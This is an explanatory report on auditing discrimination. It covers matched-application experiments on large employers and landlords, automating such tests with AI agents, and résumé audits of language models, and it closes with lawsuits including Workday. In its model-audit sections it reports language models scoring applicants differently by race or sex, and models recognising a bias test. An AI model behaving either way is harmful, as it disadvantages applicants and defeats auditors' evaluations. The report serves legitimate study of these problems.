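A company's q-value is the lowest false discovery rate among all lists made this way that include the company. Kline and colleagues found 23 companies with q-values below 5%, so they expected about one of the 23 to be innocent. They put the chance that three or more were innocent at less than 2%.

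These 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost in the experiment. Their estimated gaps ranged from 2.8 to 9.5 percentage points before the researchers adjusted for chance. The companies discriminated in filling at least 20% of their jobs. For a typical company on the list, that means jobs in at least 25 counties. This would help a plaintiff argue that discrimination was the company's regular practice, though the company could answer that 20% is far from all of its jobs.

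The list is less certain than "23 companies at 5%" suggests. Kline and colleagues tested only for discrimination against Black applicants. If they had also allowed for the possibility that some companies favor Black applicants, only eight companies would have qualified. They defend the narrower test by showing that the data give no sign of any company favoring Black applicants, but an accused company's expert would certainly challenge this choice. A much more cautious estimate of how many companies are innocent leaves 20 on the list, and a different way of calculating p-values raises the number to 35.

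The method also misses many companies that discriminate. If at most 42 of the 108 ignored race, at least 66 discriminated, and the researchers could identify only about a third of them. A company missing from the list may have had a gap too small for the experiment to detect.

### Race, sex and age compared

Sex made no difference to contact rates on average because some companies favored men and others favored women. The standard deviation of the gap across companies was 2.7 points, larger than for race. Yet the researchers could identify with the same confidence only one company that discriminated by sex, a clothing retailer that favored women and also appeared on the list for race.

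The comparison shows how the same p-value can mean different things:

| | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with p-values below 0.05 | 31 | 14 |
| Estimated companies that don't discriminate | up to 42 | up to 90 |
| Expected false accusations at that cutoff | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Expected share of accusations that are false | 7% | 32% |
| Companies with q-values below 0.05 | 23 | 1 |

An auditor using a plain 5% cutoff would be wrong about one in 14 of the companies accused of race discrimination, but about one in three of those accused of sex discrimination. Many companies had little or no gap between men and women, so a larger share of the suspicious results for sex came from chance.

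Companies contacted applicants over 40 at a rate 0.6 percentage points lower than younger applicants. This gap varied less between companies than the gaps for race and sex, and the researchers couldn't identify any one company as discriminating by age. Their applicants were aged 22 to 58, so they could have missed a company that turns away people in their sixties.

The penalty for a Black name was also about 1.4 points larger for women than for men. Someone who examined race and sex separately would miss this.

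### Industry, recruiting and federal contracts

Industry explained about half of the variation between companies in both race and sex gaps. Six of the eight auto dealers and auto-service companies were on the list of 23. After adjusting for chance, the researchers estimated an average gap of 4.0 points for this industry, compared with about 1 point for banks and freight companies. Clothing stores contacted men 6.1 points less often than women.

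Race gaps were larger in industries where workers deal with customers. Employers in those industries may expect customers to prefer white staff, but customer preference is not a legal defense to race discrimination. Within an industry, though, jobs with more customer contact did not have clearly larger gaps, so this explanation is incomplete. Companies in the same industry may also share recruiting habits.

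Centralized recruiting was the strongest predictor of a small race gap. Kline and colleagues measured centralization by counting the phone numbers from which a company called applicants. Companies that used only a few numbers tended to treat white and Black applicants more equally, perhaps because a central office follows rules while local managers use their own judgment.

Centralizing those first calls might only move discrimination to a later stage. The experiment ended when a company replied, so it can't show whom the company would have interviewed or hired. Quillian and colleagues found that callback gaps only weakly predict those outcomes.

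Federal contractors had smaller race gaps on average and were less likely to be among the 23. Eight of the 72 contractors (11%) were on the list, compared with 15 of the other 36 companies (42%). But the company with the largest gap was a contractor, so a federal contract is weak evidence that a particular company treats applicants equally. More profitable companies also had smaller gaps, which fits the economist Gary Becker's argument that discrimination costs employers money, though it doesn't prove it.

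Most of the companies used outside firms' software to receive applications. Kline and colleagues conclude that these platforms explain only 0.1% of the differences between companies in race gaps. That appears to be a misplaced decimal point, because the standard deviations in their results imply about 10%. Even the corrected figure suggests that the platform mattered much less than the company. It provides little evidence about screening software that a company sets up for itself.

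These patterns may not hold for other jobs or companies. All the jobs studied were entry-level, and a company could treat applicants for warehouse work equally but still discriminate when choosing managers. The researchers also left out companies whose websites were hard to use or that rarely advertised entry-level jobs.

### Naming and grading the companies

The researchers first described the experiment in 2021 without naming the companies, according to WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs*. In April 2024, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters) named and graded 97 of the companies. It left out 11 others that contacted very few applicants or had too few jobs in the study.

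The report card measures the race gap as a proportion instead of in percentage points. A company that contacts only 5% of applicants can't have a gap of 10 points, but it can still contact white applicants twice as often as Black ones.

Ranking companies by their measured gaps would put many in the wrong order, because chance affects every measurement. The researchers instead compared every pair of companies and estimated the probability that one discriminated more than the other. They gave an incorrect ranking four times as much weight as a correct one. For a single pair, this means giving the two companies different grades only if there is at least an 80% chance that their order is right. They then looked for the grades that best fit all the pairs together.

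This produced three grades. Genuine Parts, which sells auto parts under the NAPA name, and AutoNation, a chain of car dealers, were the only two companies to receive the worst grade. Their average estimated gap in favor of white applicants was 24%. Fourteen companies received the best grade, with an average gap of 3%, and the cable company Charter ranked best. The other 81 fell in the middle. The researchers expected these grades to put 3.9% of pairs of companies in the wrong order.

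A 24% gap means that Black applicants' contact rate was about 80% of white applicants', roughly the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Kline and colleagues note that some companies' contact rates may have fallen short of that standard, but they also write that their estimates are not a legal assessment that any company broke the law.

A second version of the report card, which also accounted for each company's industry, produced four grades and put nine companies in the worst one. These grades explained an estimated 70% of the differences between companies, up from 25%, but the expected share of company pairs ranked in the wrong order rose to 5.6%.

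Using industry makes the grades more accurate on average but can be unfair to individual companies. In the experiment, Disney contacted applicants with Black names slightly more often than those with white names, though the estimate was too imprecise to mean much. Disney got the middle grade when industry was left out and the worst grade when it was included, because most of the Disney jobs in the study were in retail stores and other retailers in its category discriminated heavily. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may misjudge companies that are unlike the rest of their industry. An investigator could reasonably use industry to decide where to look first, but Disney's grade is not evidence that Disney itself discriminated.

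The report card has separate grades for sex. Most companies contacted men and women at nearly the same rate. Four received grades indicating a strong preference for men, and four for women. On average, these eight contacted the sex they preferred about 40% more often than the other.

Kline and colleagues argue that publicity may change companies' behavior faster than enforcement, which is slow and expensive. Customers and job applicants can react to a bad grade, and executives can copy competitors with better grades. Kline told WRAL TechWire the companies doing well show that "it's possible to do better". Genuine Parts responded that it was always evaluating its practices to ensure inclusivity.

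Publishing a wrong grade can also lose a company customers or applicants without any hearing. Kline has warned against paying too much attention to rankings without considering how much each company discriminates. A company can get a bad grade with a small gap, or a good grade without treating everyone equally. The researchers therefore published an estimate and a range of uncertainty for each company alongside its grade.

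The grades also describe past conduct. The researchers named the companies three years after sending the last application, and by late 2026 the data were more than five years old. The gaps were stable during the experiment, but the experiment covered only about a year and a half of hiring, much of it during the pandemic. Since then, a company could have centralized its recruiting, replaced its managers or started using new screening software. Kline and colleagues published the data and code for their original study, so others can check the calculations. But to find out whether AutoNation still favors white applicants, or whether Charter still treats applicants almost equally, they would have to send new applications.

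## Automating tests of human decision-makers

A new test of AutoNation would require finding suitable openings, writing and submitting matched applications, keeping up any correspondence, recording the replies and analyzing the results. Software has done parts of this work for years. *AI Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Head and Metaxa, traces testing back to activists who visited housing providers in the 1940s and dates automated correspondence experiments to the 2000s.

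### Which steps software can do

A program can easily watch job sites for new postings. Kline and colleagues applied to each company's most recent posting in a county they hadn't yet covered, a rule that takes no judgment to follow.

A program also generated their résumés, drawing on about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, public high schools near the job, local employers and a collection of page layouts. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used a similar method to create 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants for 6,006 real job postings. The researchers had AI models score these applications and never sent them to employers, so the study shows only that writing matched applications no longer limits the scale of such tests.

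Submitting the applications is harder, because each company's website has its own forms. For employers that required a personality test, Kline and colleagues prepared passing answers in advance. Some companies added technical barriers to their sites during the experiment, and the researchers had to leave those companies out of later rounds. An AI agent that operates a web browser can fill in an unfamiliar form without a programmer first writing code for that form, though it may still fail a check designed to block automated software.

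Researchers usually stop at the first reply, partly because answering hundreds of recruiters by hand takes a long time. An AI agent can read a recruiter's email, use the applicant's invented history to answer a question about weekend shifts, and decline the interview. It can also transcribe voicemails and separate real invitations from automatic acknowledgments. Ordinary statistical software can do most of the analysis.

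AI agents can therefore do every step, but nobody seems to have published a test in which agents applied to real employers or landlords from start to finish.

### The 50-city rental experiment

The clearest precedent used a much simpler program. In *Racial Discrimination and Housing Outcomes in the United States Rental Market*, Christensen, Sarmiento-Barbieri and Timmins (2021) tested property managers in the 50 largest US rental markets. Their bot sent each manager three inquiries about an online rental listing, one a day for three days. Each inquiry used a different name, one distinctively white, one Black and one Hispanic, in random order. A reply counted only if it arrived within seven days and said the home was available (Adhikari, 2022, *Racial discrimination and housing outcomes in the U.S. rental market*).

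J-PAL's *Quantifying Racial Discrimination in Major US Housing Markets* describes a bot that sent 25,428 inquiries to 8,476 managers. Managers replied to 60% of inquiries sent under white names. The reply rate was 5.6 percentage points lower for Black names and 2.8 points lower for Hispanic names. Of the 50 cities tested, Chicago had the widest gap between white and Black names, at 20.2 points. That figure is probably too high. The bot tested only about 170 managers per city on average, so each city's estimate is noisy, and the largest of 50 noisy estimates is usually inflated by chance.

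The researchers then looked up who had moved in, inferring tenants' race from their surnames and location. If a manager had ignored a message under a Black or Hispanic name, the eventual tenant was 17.3% less likely to come from that group according to J-PAL, and 26% less likely according to Adhikari. The two summaries may describe different versions of the analysis. Both figures suggest that ignored messages affect who gets a home, although the listings of managers who ignore Black renters may also attract fewer of them.

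Christensen and Timmins (2021) ran a similar bot in five cities for *The Damages and Distortions from Discrimination in the Rental Housing Market*. In the first three days after a listing appeared, inquiries under Black and Hispanic names got replies 56% as often as those under white names. After a week, the figure was 96.5%. A bot can write on the first day, but a fair-housing group that needs a week to arrange a test could miss most of the discrimination.

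They also found that managers replied less often to every group after an earlier inquiry about the same home, and that the drop was steeper for Black and Hispanic names. Randomizing the order of inquiries keeps the comparison fair on average, but an auditor who sent 50 inquiries about one apartment would change the behavior the test is meant to measure.

This kind of experiment can measure discrimination across a city but, with a single inquiry from each group, says little about any one landlord.

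### AI agents on the phone

Many landlords and small employers prefer to talk by phone, and until recently only people could make those calls. In November 2026 Google began offering a free feature that lets its Gemini assistant phone businesses for users in the United States and five other countries, according to *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026). *Call4me automates outbound phone calls* (Foroudian) describes a tool that lets other AI assistants make such calls and returns a recording and transcript.

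The closest thing to an AI-run test of whether people discriminate is *Does gender influence the price of an oil change?* by Cobbery, a company that sells AI voice agents. Its agents phoned mechanics in more than 20 US cities and obtained 771 quotes for an oil change on the same model of car. The agents had identical instructions, but some used a male voice and others a female voice. The median quote was the same for both, and the other differences were small enough to be due to chance. Because each shop heard only one voice, the test could detect an average difference between quotes to male and female voices, but couldn't show whether a particular mechanic treated them differently.

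Human testers struggle to follow a script the same way every time. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) compared AI and human interviewers in real job interviews and found that the AI interviews were more structured and consistent, while still responding to what each applicant said. An AI tester would play the applicant instead of the interviewer, but it would also need to stay consistent while responding to the other person.

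A voice also conveys more than race or sex. If the "Black" voice in a test also sounds older or less friendly, the comparison is no longer fair, so an auditor would need several voices for each group. As AI callers become common, a simpler design may be possible, in which an agent openly calls on behalf of a renter named Lakisha or Emily, using the same voice each time so that only the name signals race. The result would show how a landlord treats renters who use AI assistants, which may differ from how the landlord treats renters who make their own calls.

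### Screening job advertisements

Software can also look for discrimination in job ads, without creating fictitious applicants. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Reimagine Enforcement of Workplace Discrimination Laws* (Barrett, 2021) describes research by Ian Burn, David Neumark and two colleagues on age stereotypes in job ads. They started with stereotypes of older workers from the industrial-psychology literature, then used machine learning to find phrases with related meanings in the ads. The method could detect stereotyped language even when only one sentence in an ad was closely related to a stereotype.

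This approach suits age discrimination well. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act forbids job ads that indicate a preference based on age, and the EEOC can investigate age discrimination without first receiving a charge. A program could read every ad on a large job site each night at no cost to employers.

Software that scans job ads for phrases such as "digital native" can help choose which employers to test with matched applications from older and younger people. It is less useful as proof that a company rejects older people. A manager may have copied the phrase from another ad, and the software may also flag legitimate requirements, such as skill with computers. It would also miss an employer that never hires anyone over 50 but writes neutral ads.

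### How many applications a test needs

Cheap applications matter because it takes so many to detect a modest gap at one employer. If *p* is the average contact rate and *d* is the gap between two groups, the number of applications needed from each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance test, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With a contact rate of 24%, detecting the 2.1-point average gap that Kline and colleagues found requires about 6,500 applications per group. Detecting an 8-point gap requires only about 450, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

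There seems to be no good published figure for the cost of running a test application by hand. The table is based on an assumed cost of $12.50, for half an hour of work at $25 an hour to write the application, submit it and record the reply. The software cost of about $0.60 is that figure divided by 21, because Cobbery claims its agents cost 21 times less than human callers. The table is also based on an assumed eight applications per opening, as in Kline and colleagues' experiment.

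| Gap at one employer | Applications in total | Openings needed | Cost by hand | Cost by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 points | 13,000 | 1,625 | $162,500 | $7,800 |
| 4 points | 3,600 | 450 | $45,000 | $2,200 |
| 8 points | 900 | 113 | $11,250 | $540 |

The software figures may be too low. Cobbery was advertising its own product, and its comparison was for phone calls. Retell AI's *10 Best AI Voice Agents for Healthcare in 2026 (Tested and Ranked)*, also by a vendor, lists a price of $0.07 a minute, excluding the language model and phone line. Five minutes would cost at least $0.35, compared with about $2 for a person, so software would cut the cost of talking time by a factor of six at most. If it saved only that much on applications, the 8-point test would cost about $1,900. The table also leaves out the cost of building the system and paying people to check its work. For a small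 project, that could exceed everything in the last column.

Even so, the savings could let auditors attempt more. Looking for 8-point gaps at 500 employers would cost about $5.6 million by hand, more than twice what the EEOC spent on litigation in fiscal 2025. With software, it would cost $270,000 on the table's figures, or a little under $1 million with the smaller saving. Auditors could also afford to look for a 4-point gap, which is about the average among the auto dealers and auto-service companies in Kline and colleagues' study.

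The formula treats the two groups as separate samples. Sending both applications in a pair to the same job removes some of the chance variation, which reduces the number of applications needed. With about 500 applications per group, Kline and colleagues' standard errors were often around 2 points. At that precision, detecting the average gap would take about 3,600 applications per group instead of 6,500.

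An auditor testing many employers might also need a significance cutoff stricter than 5% to keep the false discovery rate low, especially for sex discrimination, and this would require sending more applications.

### Why the number of openings still matters

The number of jobs an employer posts limits even an automated audit. By the simple formula, Kline and colleagues would have needed 13 times their target of 125 openings to detect the average gap at one company, or about seven times with the better precision. A national retailer might post that many suitable jobs in a reasonable time, but most employers never will.

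If auditors sent eight test applications for each opening, a business that fills 20 entry-level jobs a year could receive 160. That is enough to detect a gap of about 19 percentage points, such as contacting 34% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants. Sending 80 applications for each opening would make smaller gaps detectable, but the test applications could easily outnumber the real ones and alert the business to the test.

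Cheaper tests therefore mainly expose moderate discrimination by large employers and severe discrimination by medium-sized ones. Small employers and landlords remain hard to test by counting replies, though a paired test can still catch a landlord lying about a vacancy.

An auditor can use the available openings more efficiently by testing in two stages. The auditor might first send 100 applications to each of several hundred employers, then send more to those with the largest gaps. The auditor should judge those employers mainly on the second-stage results, because some of their first-stage gaps were large partly by chance.

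### Fake applicants and suspicious recruiters

Recruiters now have good reason to look for fake applicants. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) reports that the news organization got more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising for an engineer. Many were plainly fake. Applicants shared phone numbers, gave home addresses in commercial areas, used identical résumé layouts and had nearly empty LinkedIn profiles. Their answers to "Why do you want to work with us?" followed the same four-sentence pattern.

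A careless automated audit would leave the same traces. Kline and colleagues avoided some of them by never using a name, phone number or email address twice at the same company. But recruiters now routinely check LinkedIn, and building convincing online histories for thousands of invented people would be much harder and involve more deception.

Employers are also changing how they hire. *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) cites a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, which found that more than half of employers had added an extra human interview. An extra interview matters little for a test that ends at the first reply, but an identity check on the application form would stop the test entirely. Testers also can't reach jobs filled through an employer's own outreach, which The Markup turned to when it took its ad off the big job sites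 after less than a day.

Suspicion also makes discrimination harder to measure. If a recruiter discards half of all applications as probable fakes, regardless of race, a 24% contact rate falls to 12% and an 8-point gap shrinks to 4 points. The auditor would then need about 1,040 applications per group to detect the gap, instead of 450.

The recruiter might also be quicker to suspect that an applicant is AI if they have certain names. That would be disparate treatment, and it would affect real people. Cawley (2026), in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they thought were AI. A matched test would include this discrimination in the overall gap but couldn't separate it from other kinds.

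An employer that learns to recognize testers could treat them equally while still discriminating against real applicants. Auditors should therefore be cautious about clearing an employer based on a test it may have noticed.

### Keeping the applications matched

If an auditor asks a language model to write one résumé for Emily and another for Lakisha, the résumés may differ in more than the name, which can spoil the test without the auditor noticing. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write résumés for names that suggested different races and sexes. The résumés for women described less experience, and those for Asian and Hispanic names more often included signs of immigration, such as foreign education. An employer who preferred the men's résumés in such a test might be responding only to the extra experience.

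The auditor can prevent this by having the model write both applications before anyone assigns the names. A separate program randomly decides which applicant gets which text. The texts can then differ enough to avoid suspicion without biasing the comparison.

Follow-up emails need similar care, since a recruiter's message usually addresses the applicant by name. Software can replace the name with a neutral placeholder before the model reads the message, then restore the name in the reply. The auditor should also keep every message, so an employer's expert can check whether the two groups of applicants wrote differently.

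The same AI model should write both applications in a pair. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that AI systems that score applications prefer some models' writing, regardless of the candidate's quality. If one model wrote for the white applicants and another for the Black applicants, an employer's screening software could produce a gap between the two groups that was caused by the choice of model rather than by race.

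### The burden on employers

Automation makes it cheaper to send test applications, but not to read them. Reading the 13,000 applications in the largest test in the table would take a recruiter about 433 hours at two minutes each. At $25 an hour, that would cost the employer nearly $11,000, more than the auditor paid to send the applications. Employers that don't discriminate would bear the same cost as those that do. Knowledge at Wharton's *Uncovering Hiring Bias* notes that fake résumés can anger human-resources staff who are trying to recruit real people.

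A company might tolerate one audit, but if applications cost 60 cents each, a dozen groups could test it in the same month. Auditors could reduce the burden by capping the number of applications per opening and spreading them over many locations. They could also register their plans with a neutral body before starting, which would prevent duplicate tests and make it harder to publish only the most striking results.

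A job site could help by giving approved auditors test accounts that employers can't distinguish from real ones. The site's bot detection then wouldn't block the auditors, and they wouldn't have to take the legal risks of evading a security check. But employers pay many of these sites, so few sites are likely to volunteer.

Wharton researchers have tried a method that avoids deception. Employers rate résumés they know are invented, and in return the researchers introduce them to real candidates who match their preferences. This wastes less of employers' time than fake applications do, and it can cover jobs that are hard to test with fake applications. It is much less useful for enforcement, because an employer that discriminates can decline to take part or give careful answers.

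Automated testers may also get replies from a chatbot instead of a person. According to Spencer Fane's *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026), chatbots increasingly answer renters' questions about availability, price and screening criteria before a leasing agent gets involved. The chatbot might treat renters differently, or it might answer every renter politely while the agent who takes over discriminates. An auditor should, where possible, record which messages came from software, and should continue some conversations until a person replies.

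## Testing decision software directly

Decision software scores, ranks or rejects applicants for jobs, housing or credit. An auditor with access to it can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name, and repeat this thousands of times without taking up recruiters' time. The auditor also doesn't need to invent applicants that a recruiter would believe.

The matched applicants in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* show how much this helps. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a language model from 2023, judged 24,024 pairs and gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of them. In the other 1,396 pairs, it advanced only the white applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. The gap is

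(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points,

about the same as the average gap that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. If race had made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should have split roughly evenly. The actual split is more than 13 standard deviations from that.

Because the software's answers match in most pairs, random variation obscures the gap less. An auditor would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 13,000 applications to 1,625 openings when testing a human employer. The auditor also doesn't have to wait for more job postings.

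Testing software might even show whether race changed the result in one person's case, which most individual plaintiffs fail to prove. If software rejected a Black applicant, someone could rerun her application under a white name and compare the results. The rerun would need the same version of the software with the same settings, and it could miss discrimination if the model used her college, rather than her name, as a proxy for race.

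A result that changes with the name looks like disparate treatment, which federal agencies still pursue. But Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that lawyers usually challenge software as disparate impact, because it is hard to attribute intent to a model. They add that some lawyers are reconsidering that approach now that "reasoning" models write out what look like motives.

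### Whether the law fits software

Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that disparate-impact law suits software better than it suits people. They give three reasons:

- **Consistency.** Software applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas a manager may judge identical résumés differently before and after lunch. Even a language model that answers with some randomness has stable tendencies over many answers. An investigator can run it on a group of applicants and compare the results by race.
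- **Replicability.** An investigator can run the software again with one input removed. The employer has to defend a particular model instead of a manager's overall impression, and the plaintiff can test a proposed alternative. The software is also a specific practice, which the women who sued Wal-Mart struggled to identify.
- **Flatness.** This is Kim and Eisler's word for a single fixed process, without a manager's overlapping motives, moods and habits. Nobody may understand how a large model reaches its scores, but an investigator can still compare them. Nobody can see inside a manager's head either.

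On this view, few lawsuits have succeeded because applicants lack information, and the law itself is adequate.

Many legal scholars had concluded the opposite. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explained how software that learns from past decisions can reproduce past discrimination. They warned that an employer could often defend such software by showing that it predicts what it was built to predict. In 2017, Pauline Kim called disparate-impact law "a poor fit" for data-driven hiring. Ifeoma Ajunwa argued in 2021 that opaque models and trade-secret claims obstruct plaintiffs.

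Kim and Eisler have the stronger argument about measuring disparities. An investigator who has the software and a suitable set of applicants can measure a disparity in its decisions far more precisely than in those of any human recruiter.

Their argument weakens once the employer responds. They expect a company that can't explain its model to struggle to prove it is job-related. But an employer can defend a test by showing that people with higher scores do better work, without explaining why. Suppose a warehouse's supervisors have always underrated Black workers, and its software learned from their ratings. The software's scores will match those ratings well, which is the problem Barocas and Selbst described.

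Ajunwa's objection overlaps with Kim and Eisler's position, since both say plaintiffs can't get the information they need. They disagree about whether to call that a failure of the law. A court applies legal rules when it dismisses an applicant's lawsuit for lack of statistics or protects the model as a trade secret, so the problem of missing information is hard to separate from a failure of the law.

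### What résumé audits of language models have found

An, Huang and colleagues tested only OpenAI's GPT in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). They later expanded the experiment to five models and about 361,000 fictitious résumés, as they describe in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). Work experience, education and skills varied at random, and names suggested race and sex. Each model scored the résumés from 0 to 100. All five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

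The table compares the scores GPT-3.5 gave other groups with those it gave white men. The last column shows the effect if an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants.

| | Difference in score | Change in chance of advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 points |

With equal numbers of men and women, Black applicants as a whole would score only about 0.07 below white applicants, so an auditor who compared applicants by race alone would find almost no difference.

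Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, instead started with real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, which they obtained through a public-records request. For each of 801 applicants, they made eight versions of the résumé and interview transcript, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight language models rated the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers told it to follow the EEOC's guidelines.

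The later models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also tended to favor Black applicants. Nine of the 13 models released since 2024 did so by statistically significant margins of 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and the other four had no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for differences by sex favored women, one of them by 5.8 points.

The most careful test of recent models, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found even less evidence of discrimination. It sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, made yes-or-no decisions about them, or ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white people and another group remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the models decided whom to shortlist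 for a job, the gap in shortlisting rates between applicants with Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

These results don't show that every current model is free of discrimination. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles in each field and signaled race only through names. They could rule out a moderate penalty in job rankings, but not in rankings for loans or medical care.

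### Why the audits disagree

One possible explanation is that older models absorbed prejudice from the internet and developers then overcorrected in newer ones. In *Auditing large language models*, the published version of their study, Gaebler and colleagues similarly suspect that later training meant to remove bias caused the tilt towards women and minorities.

But audits of GPT-3.5 alone have conflicting results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* it favored white people and men. An and colleagues found that it favored women and penalized Black men, and Gaebler and colleagues found that it favored women and minorities. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two more audits of a single version of GPT-3.5, one that found extensive racial and gender bias and one that found neither. A change between model generations can't explain these differences, and *Can LLMs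 Hire Fairly?* claims a reversal but includes only one model from 2023.

The design of the test must therefore matter. The studies used different jobs, applicants and instructions, and required different kinds of answer. In an experiment described in the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), models ranking résumés tended to favor white-sounding names. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of the job ad could reverse the bias. Models favored nonwhite candidates when the ad used inclusive language and penalized them when it used phrases about cultural fit.

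The order in which candidates are listed can also affect the software's decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being first on a list of four helped a candidate about as much as any racial or gender difference they measured, and possibly more. Software can therefore be less consistent than Kim and Eisler suggest, although an auditor can cancel out the order effect by rotating the list.

Models can also recognize a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for the names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When the researchers later asked what the request had been for, 89% of responses identified it as a test of fairness or bias, although the question had not suggested this. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may have occurred because the applications were the same, not because the models recognized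 a test. Either way, the test does not show how a model would choose between real candidates, who are never identical.

The researchers avoided this by varying the candidates' quality. In any one list, the Black candidate might be the strongest or the weakest, but across hundreds of lists each group appeared equally often at every level of quality. With this design, only 2% of the models' responses mentioned, unprompted, that the task was a test.

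This design is easy to get wrong. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, rewording the instructions seemed to bias the models against Black applicants, but the applications with Black names in that subset were weaker. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference almost disappeared.

All these researchers tested general-purpose models with instructions they had written themselves. An employer's product may use the same model with different instructions, or a different kind of software. Even if researchers find no discrimination in their tests of GPT-5.6, a company that screens applicants with it may still discriminate.

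### How four cases came to light

iTutorGroup hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. Its software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to the EEOC's complaint, one applicant was rejected when she gave her real date of birth, then offered an interview when she reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical information, which was in effect a paired test. The company settled with the EEOC for $365,000 in 2023.

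**Meta.** In 2016 journalists at ProPublica bought a housing ad on Facebook and found that they could exclude users by race. HUD filed its own complaint in 2018, and the Justice Department sued in 2022. By then the case also covered the software that chooses who sees an ad from among the eligible users. That software can skew the audience even when the advertiser excludes nobody. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a system to make the mix of people who see a housing ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it.

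In 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, learned by email that the screening service SafeRent had turned her down for an apartment near Boston. She and other renters argued that SafeRent's score relied on credit history and ignored the voucher, which guarantees the landlord part of the rent. The company settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores voucher holders (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025, *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*).

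Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform, and the employers rejected every application. Kim and Eisler note that the rejections often came outside business hours, and that one came less than an hour after he applied. Mobley, who is Black and over 40, sued Workday in 2023.

A fixed age cutoff is about the easiest kind of discrimination to detect, because changing one date on the application reverses the result. Mobley's only evidence was the timing of his rejections. An instant rejection suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show whether race or age affected the decision.

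### Workday in late 2026

Although Workday sells the software and doesn't hire its customers' workers, a federal judge let disparate-impact claims against it proceed in July 2024 on the theory that it acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age-discrimination case, finding that the plaintiff, Mobley, had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI recommendations (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025).

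Kim and Eisler cite that phrase as evidence that courts can treat software as one practice. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is low and that courts look harder after the two sides exchange evidence. *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Workday has also disputed whether the age law allows this kind of claim. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

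More than 15,000 people have joined the age case, and the plaintiffs also want to represent applicants nationwide over race, sex and disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to refuse that request and to break up the age case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its main arguments:

- The lawsuit concerns three separate features, which two companies built using different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
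- For most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that the features scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that didn't.

The first argument is against treating the software as one uniform process. If each employer's settings change the results substantially, the court may see hundreds of different practices, much as the Supreme Court did with Wal-Mart's managers. If the settings only change which jobs use the same scoring model, the plaintiffs have a stronger case that it is one practice.

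The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail whatever software an employer uses. It would be better to compare the gap between older and younger applicants before and after employers switched a feature on, but that would require the missing ages. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

### What investigators need

Chien and colleagues examined 15 lawsuits, complaints and agency actions over discrimination by software. Their review shows what investigators repeatedly lacked, but it can't show how often such cases succeed because the researchers didn't try to find every case.

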